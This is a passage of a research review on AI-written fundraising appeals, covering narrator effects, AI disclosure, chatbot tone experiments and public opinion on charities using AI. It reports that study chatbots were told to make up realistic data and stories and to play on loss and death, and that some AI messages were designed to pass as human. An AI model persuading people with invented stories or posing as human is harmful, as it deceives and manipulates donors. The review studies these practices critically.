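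A second experiment, with 355 people and a story about a bereaved student, suggested that the pattern arose from sympathy for the person in need. The fundraiser's perceived credibility didn't explain it. In the third, with 663 people, the pattern disappeared when the story was about an anonymous group instead of a named person. Talhelm suggests that readers suspect manipulation when a human describes their own suffering, but are less suspicious of a machine. He proposed this explanation after seeing a result he hadn't predicted, so it needs a separate test.

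The differences in the first experiment are also surprisingly large. Switching the narrator changed gifts by about 25 tokens, or roughly one standard deviation, which is about ten times the average effect of identifying a victim in Lee and Feeley's review. An effect this large from a change of pronouns deserves replication by another team before charities rewrite their appeals.

All readers knew when an appeal came from an AI, and Chicago Booth's article concludes that disclosing the use of AI need not reduce donations. It also reports that AI messages designed to pass as human did worse. Niu and colleagues found, by contrast, that letters stopped raising extra money once readers learned that AI was involved. The table may partly explain the difference. An AI fundraiser received 30 fewer tokens than a human one for a third-person story, and did better than a human only with the first-person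 story. Most people who raise money for a sick relative write in the third person, so these figures would give them good reason to worry about an AI label.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025), the paper behind the article, presents the results as guidance for charities using AI. Following this guidance is difficult because an AI has never been ill or lost a home. A first-person appeal from a chatbot would have to borrow a real patient's voice or make one up.

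### Gloomy and cheerful chatbots

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) built eight versions of a fundraising chatbot on GPT-4o for *The Bots of Persuasion*. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. They told the pessimistic versions to focus on loss and death and never to mention hope. The 360 participants each chatted with one version for three minutes about a fictional wildlife charity, then said how much of an imaginary €10 they would donate.

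The eight versions did not differ significantly in the amounts people chose (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots did slightly better than optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.05) and tone explained only about 1% of the variation. The researchers tested three traits, and even if none had any effect, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one result this strong. They describe their earlier experiment inconsistently, in one place as favouring optimism and in another as finding that tone had no effect on donations.

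The pessimistic chatbots had clearer effects on how people felt. Participants who talked with them were in a worse mood and thought the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent. People who trusted a chatbot more tended to give more, so pessimism should have reduced donations if trust were all that mattered. Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave to relieve the bad mood the chatbot had put them in, but they didn't test this, and the money was imaginary. A charity that used a pessimistic chatbot would upset its supporters and might not raise any more money.

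Emotional chatbots did no better than rational ones. With about 180 people in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, so a small advantage for either is still possible. The two were also sometimes hard to tell apart. In a separate check, only 38% of those who talked with the pessimistic, submissive and rational version recognised it as rational, perhaps because talk of dying animals sounds emotional even with statistics.

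All eight chatbots had instructions to make up realistic data and stories, which was harmless because the charity was fictional. In a YouGov poll of 2,097 British people, described in Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026), 69% opposed real charities using AI to create fictional stories or images of the kind of people they help. Opposition fell to 44% when AI wrote up the experiences of real people and someone checked the result, while 31% found that acceptable.
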